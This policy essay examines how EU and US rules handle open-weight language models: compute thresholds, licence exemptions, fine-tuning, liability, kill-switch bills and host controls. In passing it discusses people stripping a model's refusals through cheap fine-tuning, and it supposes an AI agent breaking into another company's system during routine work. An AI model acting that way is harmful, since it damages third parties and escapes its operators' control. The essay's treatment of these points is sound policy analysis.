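The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for "general-purpose" models, which include large language models. Under Article 53, a developer that puts one on the European market must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives the first two duties for open-source models. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains that, to qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model.

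The exemption saves some paperwork, but a developer that qualifies still needs the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The developer loses the exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk", which roughly means that the model is capable enough to cause large-scale harm in the EU. It must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. This distinction makes sense because customers need fewer documents from the developer when they can examine the model themselves, but publishing the weights doesn't make a model less useful for a cyberattack.

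The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each weight in use. Llama 3.1 405B used all its weights on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the limit. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights per token, so it would reach the limit at about 40 trillion tokens. Large 4, which uses 49 billion, would reach it at about 34 trillion. Meta trained one of its Llama 4 models on roughly 40 trillion tokens, and reinforcement learning adds more operations, so both new models could well be over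 the limit.

Training compute is a crude measure of a model's capability. The base model for DeepSeek R1 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of the limit, although R1 was a stronger reasoner than Llama 3.1.

### Which licences qualify

The Commission published guidelines on these rules in July 2025. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. A licence that withholds any of the four rights does not count as open source. Nor does one that allows only research, restricts users above a certain size or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses, but the guidelines accept proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

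Neither company's newest large model seems to qualify. The last two columns of this table are inferred from the licences and the rule of thumb.

| Release | Does the licence qualify? | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 operations | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | Yes, Apache 2.0 | About 56 trillion | Exempt |
| Mistral Large 3 | Yes, Apache 2.0 | About 41 trillion | Exempt if below the line |
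| Muse Spark Open | No, larger hosts need Meta's permission | About 40 trillion | Not exempt |
| Mistral Large 4 | No, commercial hosts need a separate licence | About 34 trillion | Not exempt |

Muse Spark Open's licence alone seems to disqualify it from the exemption, so Kitson was probably wrong to present the release as taking advantage of it. Meta's ban on military and critical infrastructure uses might pass as a safety restriction, but its revenue limit for hosts has no obvious connection with safety.

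Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Fine-tuning Muse Spark Open on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks on filtered models, takes about 8 × 10^19 operations. If the original took 10^25, the fine-tuning would fall below the threshold by a factor of more than 40,000.

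This means a hospital that trains a model to follow its record-keeping conventions doesn't have to file a developer's paperwork. It also means that a person who removes the model's refusals doesn't become its developer under the Act, although ordinary criminal law still applies to what they do with it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the original developer's duties continue for the model's lifetime. Meta can't document copies it has never seen, so it has to consider altered versions in its risk assessment before release.

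### Lobbying and enforcement in Europe

Mistral helped shape these rules. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had argued publicly that the law should regulate products that use AI, not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, also lobbied against strict rules. Another developer, the image-generator company Stability AI, warned in *Grassroots innovation in open models* that the draft could unintentionally stifle innovation in open models.

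The final EU AI Act kept binding rules but applied the strictest ones only to models with systemic risk. Less than three months after the political deal on the Act, Mistral launched its first closed flagship model and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because they had understood the argument for lighter rules as a call to support an independent European developer of open models. Mistral had an interest in open weights, but it also wanted fewer legal duties for any model it sold.

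In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in parts of the EU AI Act. Mistral nevertheless signed the Commission's code of practice that month. The code is voluntary and gives developers practical guidance on meeting Article 53 and Article 55, which covers systemic risk (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

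Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, its maximum fine would be about $4.9 billion. Mistral's would be €15 million until its turnover passed €500 million.

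The Act also lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Mistral could comply by closing its own service, deleting its download page and telling its licensed hosts to stop. It could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded, so this power is much weaker against Large 4 than against a closed model.

### The United States: monitoring, liability and encouragement

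The US government set out its first detailed position on published weights in July 2024, in a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in future. It advised the government to collect evidence about marginal risk, evaluate it and be ready to act.

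This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues had just found that most studies of misuse didn't measure added risk. But monitoring works less well for open weights than for most products. A regulator can order a recall of a dangerous car part, but if a published model proves dangerous, it can act only on the next one. The known misuse cases involving Mixtral and Llama 3 also took about a year and a half to surface. Monitoring therefore can't rely on reports of harm and needs to include tests before release.

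California tried a stricter approach the same year. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparably serious damage, and the state could have sued those that failed to. The duty would have extended to copies that other people fine-tuned using less than a set amount of computing.

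Meta and other opponents objected that a developer would be liable for changes it couldn't control. They might say that a steel company isn't liable for every knife made from its steel. Supporters could reply that developers know people will remove a model's refusals, and that a developer who bears none of the resulting harm will publish too readily. The made-up model described earlier has a 95% chance of bringing 10 units of benefit and a 5% chance of doing 300 units of harm. A liable developer would withhold it, and should, because the expected harm of 15 units exceeds the expected benefit of 9.5.

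But the developer doesn't receive all 10 units, because much of the benefit goes to other people, including customers of closed labs who get a lower price. If the chance of harm were only 1%, publishing would be worth 9.9 − 3, or 6.9 units, to society. A developer that received only 2 of the 10 units and paid for all the harm would expect to lose about 1, so it wouldn't publish. Liability for altered copies can therefore prevent good releases as well as bad ones. A duty of reasonable care reduces this problem, because a careful developer doesn't pay for the harm, but courts must still decide what counts as reasonable care when no known safeguard survives tampering.

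Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He gave a different reason, saying that it regulated models by their size and cost and could have missed smaller, equally dangerous ones. After the dispute, state legislators shifted their attention from liability to transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Meta set up political action committees in 2025 to support state candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

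A draft statute by Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, treats whoever fine-tunes a model as the developer of the altered version. This would protect Meta from liability for altered copies, but an anonymous person who removes a model's refusals is hard to find and unlikely to be able to pay for a catastrophe. Senate negotiators were discussing a general duty of care for AI companies in September 2026, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A court applying such a duty to published weights would also have to decide who is responsible for altered copies.

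The Trump administration at first encouraged developers to publish weights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said open models had geostrategic value because they could become world standards in business and research. The plan left the decision to publish to the developer, and proposed easier access to computing for researchers and start-ups. Officials' tone changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift after months in which officials had dismissed such concerns.

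### The June order

The White House issued an executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security on 1 June 2026, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). The order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) nevertheless describes a licensing system in practice, because the government had also pushed Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict particular models.

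Thirty days of testing matter more for published weights than for a closed model. In June, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release, which it couldn't have done if the model had already been on thousands of private disks. An official who has doubts about a closed model can allow its release and change course later, but has to stop published weights before anyone downloads them. If the framework works as intended, officials are therefore likely to be stricter with published weights than with closed models.

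It is hard to tell whether they are. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A voluntary arrangement also gives Washington little control over Mistral, which can publish from France.

Meta faces another voluntary deadline, because the White House task force on AI has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Meta is one of the six companies that agreed to do so, according to Reuters (December 2026). The auditors will arrive too late for Muse Spark Open but could examine Meta's next release.

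### What the bills would do to a publisher

Three major proposals were under consideration in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has become law.

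The first version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, lists releasing a model's weights as a possible "substantial modification" to the model. Before or at the same time as such a modification, the developer must publish a report with the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. Meta published a model card with Muse Spark Open and promised the full report later. Under this rule, the card would have had to contain all the required results.

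The fine for a late report is at most $1 million a day, so a month's delay would cost up to $30 million, less than two hours of Meta's 2024 revenue. The bill might not even cover the model, because it applies only above 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. By the same rule of thumb, Muse Spark Open would need the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens to reach that level, and Large 4 about 340 trillion. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep finding ways to train strong models with less computing. A bill written this way could leave out most open-weight models, including Chinese ones, while covering the closed models they nearly match.

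The July text is also unclear about marginal risk. It counts help with a biological or cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", so Meta could argue that a downloadable Chinese model already makes the help available. But a separate clause excludes information available elsewhere only if the source is not an AI model. Together, these clauses probably stop developers from using each other's releases as an excuse, at least for information, which would limit how far small increases in risk add up.

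Another clause treats unauthorised modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report within 72 hours of learning about it. Taken literally, this might include someone outside Meta removing Muse Spark Open's refusals in breach of Meta's licence. The sponsors were more likely thinking of intruders, and the duty to secure weights covers only "nonpublic" ones.

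According to an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, the July bill also allows officials to suspend a model's development or deployment. Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. The new version would therefore leave Meta free to set most of its own limits, as it does now.

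**MONITOR.** Sen. Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This suits open weights fairly well, because the government decides while it can still stop the release. It is harder to decide what the approval should cover. If every altered version of an approved model needs its own approval, hospitals and small companies will have to ask permission to fine-tune. If altered versions need no approval, the government has to consider everything other people could turn the model into before it approves the original. Schiff also backed independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). They could watch how Mistral tests a model, but not what happens after somebody downloads it.

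The **SAFE AI** draft would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before use, and models would have to meet government standards. Evaluators could remove a model's refusals and measure what it could still do. Neither Meta nor Mistral has shown that it did this with its final weights. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This rule might not cover a criminal who tells Large 4 to attack a bank, because the criminal intends the attack. It might cover an agent that breaks into another company's system while doing routine work for a hospital. Mistral could then owe damages for a copy that it couldn't monitor or switch off and that the hospital might have fine-tuned.

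The sponsors also promise "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary would get this power almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight models stay three months behind closed ones, the models people can download by then will probably be much more capable than today's best closed models. An emergency order would do little to stop models that developers had already published.

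### Duties that assume the developer is still in control

A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

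Developers cannot shut down every copy of a model once its weights are published, so a shutdown requirement that covers every copy bans publication of the models it applies to. Limiting the requirement to copies the developer controls, as SB 1047's sponsors did, lets developers avoid it by publishing. Either choice can be defended, but legislators should make it openly, because a ban on open weights would otherwise look like a technical requirement.

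Rules on labelling AI-generated material face the same problem. The blog post *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* criticises a California bill that would require disclosures that are very hard to remove, arguing that a user with the weights could patch out a watermarking step in an afternoon. The bill would impose this duty only where it is technically feasible, which may exempt publishers of weights altogether.

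| Rule | Closed model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Covers the product with its filters and monitoring | Has to cover what remains after somebody removes the safeguards |
| Blocking a release | Officials can reconsider later | Officials have to decide before publication |
| Shutdown or recall | The developer can switch the model off | Reaches hosts and download pages, but not private copies |
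| Usage monitoring and identity checks | The developer can check every customer | Each host can check its own customers |
| Incident reporting | The developer has logs | The developer depends on hosts, victims and the press |
| Required corrections | The developer updates the model for everyone | Operators decide whether to install the new version |

### Points of control that remain

Once a model's weights are published, governments can act most usefully through the companies that host it. Hosts see requests, know who pays and can remove a model within hours. A law could require them to check the identity of heavy users, keep logs for a limited time and act on warnings from the developer. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers, a measure aimed at hackers who rent American machines. It would also have made the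 companies report some foreign customers who trained large AI models.

Such rules cover more users when a model is hard to run. Few people can afford the eight data-centre chips that the standard version of Large 4 needs, so most would have to go through a host. Muse Spark Open fits on two desktop computers, which a criminal group could buy. Stricter checks also burden honest customers. A law firm that wanted to keep its requests private would have to buy machines or accept the host's logs, and most small firms would have to accept the logs.

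Model repositories such as Hugging Face are easier to regulate because there are few large ones. Governments could require them to remove models advertised for criminal use, much as copyright law makes sites respond to complaints. Even partial enforcement would make the thousands of models without safeguards on Hugging Face harder for casual users to find. Anyone with a copy could still pass it on privately, as happened with the first LLaMA. A rule that is too broad would also take useful models away from security teams, including Hugging Face's own.

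Governments can regulate future models through the large computing clusters used to train them. Training a flagship model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, which is hard to hide, and a government can set conditions before training starts. Controls on large clusters do not prevent fine-tuning. The attacks on filtered models by O'Brien and colleagues needed only two chips, and a rule requiring cloud companies to investigate every rental of that size would affect a huge number of ordinary customers.

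Some controls don't depend on the model, so they still work when every safeguard in its weights has failed. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and software makers can fix flaws before attackers use them. These measures won't stop fraud or propaganda.

### What one country can achieve

A government can stop only developers in its jurisdiction from publishing weights. Raschka estimates that the best American open-weight model is weaker than the best Chinese one, so blocking American releases now would keep very little from criminals. It would also leave buyers who avoid Chinese models with a weaker alternative.

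The case is different if an American or European developer wants to publish a model as good as the best closed ones. Blocking it might gain about three months before a Chinese lab published a similar model, or six to seven months for hacking ability, by Barry's estimate. Security teams could use that time to fix flaws. Neither Meta nor Mistral has recently published a model that good, so this is an argument for governments having the power to block publication but rarely using it.

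Governments can also restrict foreign models at home. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill by Sen. Josh Hawley that would ban imports of Chinese AI technology, and in October 2026 TechCentral reported that US federal agencies could no longer use DeepSeek. An agency may have good reasons to avoid a model it suspects of hidden behaviour. But a general import ban would mostly restrict law-abiding companies and weaken their position with closed labs.

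EU rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, including Chinese developers. A large fine matters to a developer with European customers or offices, but much less to one that only posts weights online. A developer can also exclude the region, as Meta did with Llama 4. That took away European companies' legal right to run the models but did not stop criminals there from downloading them.

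Only the Chinese government can readily stop Moonshot, Zhipu or DeepSeek from publishing weights. It might want to, since a downloadable model that can be used to hack American hospitals can also be used to hack Chinese ones. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could start with a shared test for a few extreme abilities and a promise to withhold the weights of any model found to have them. Each government could check the other country's published models by downloading them, but it would discover a violation only after the weights had been released.
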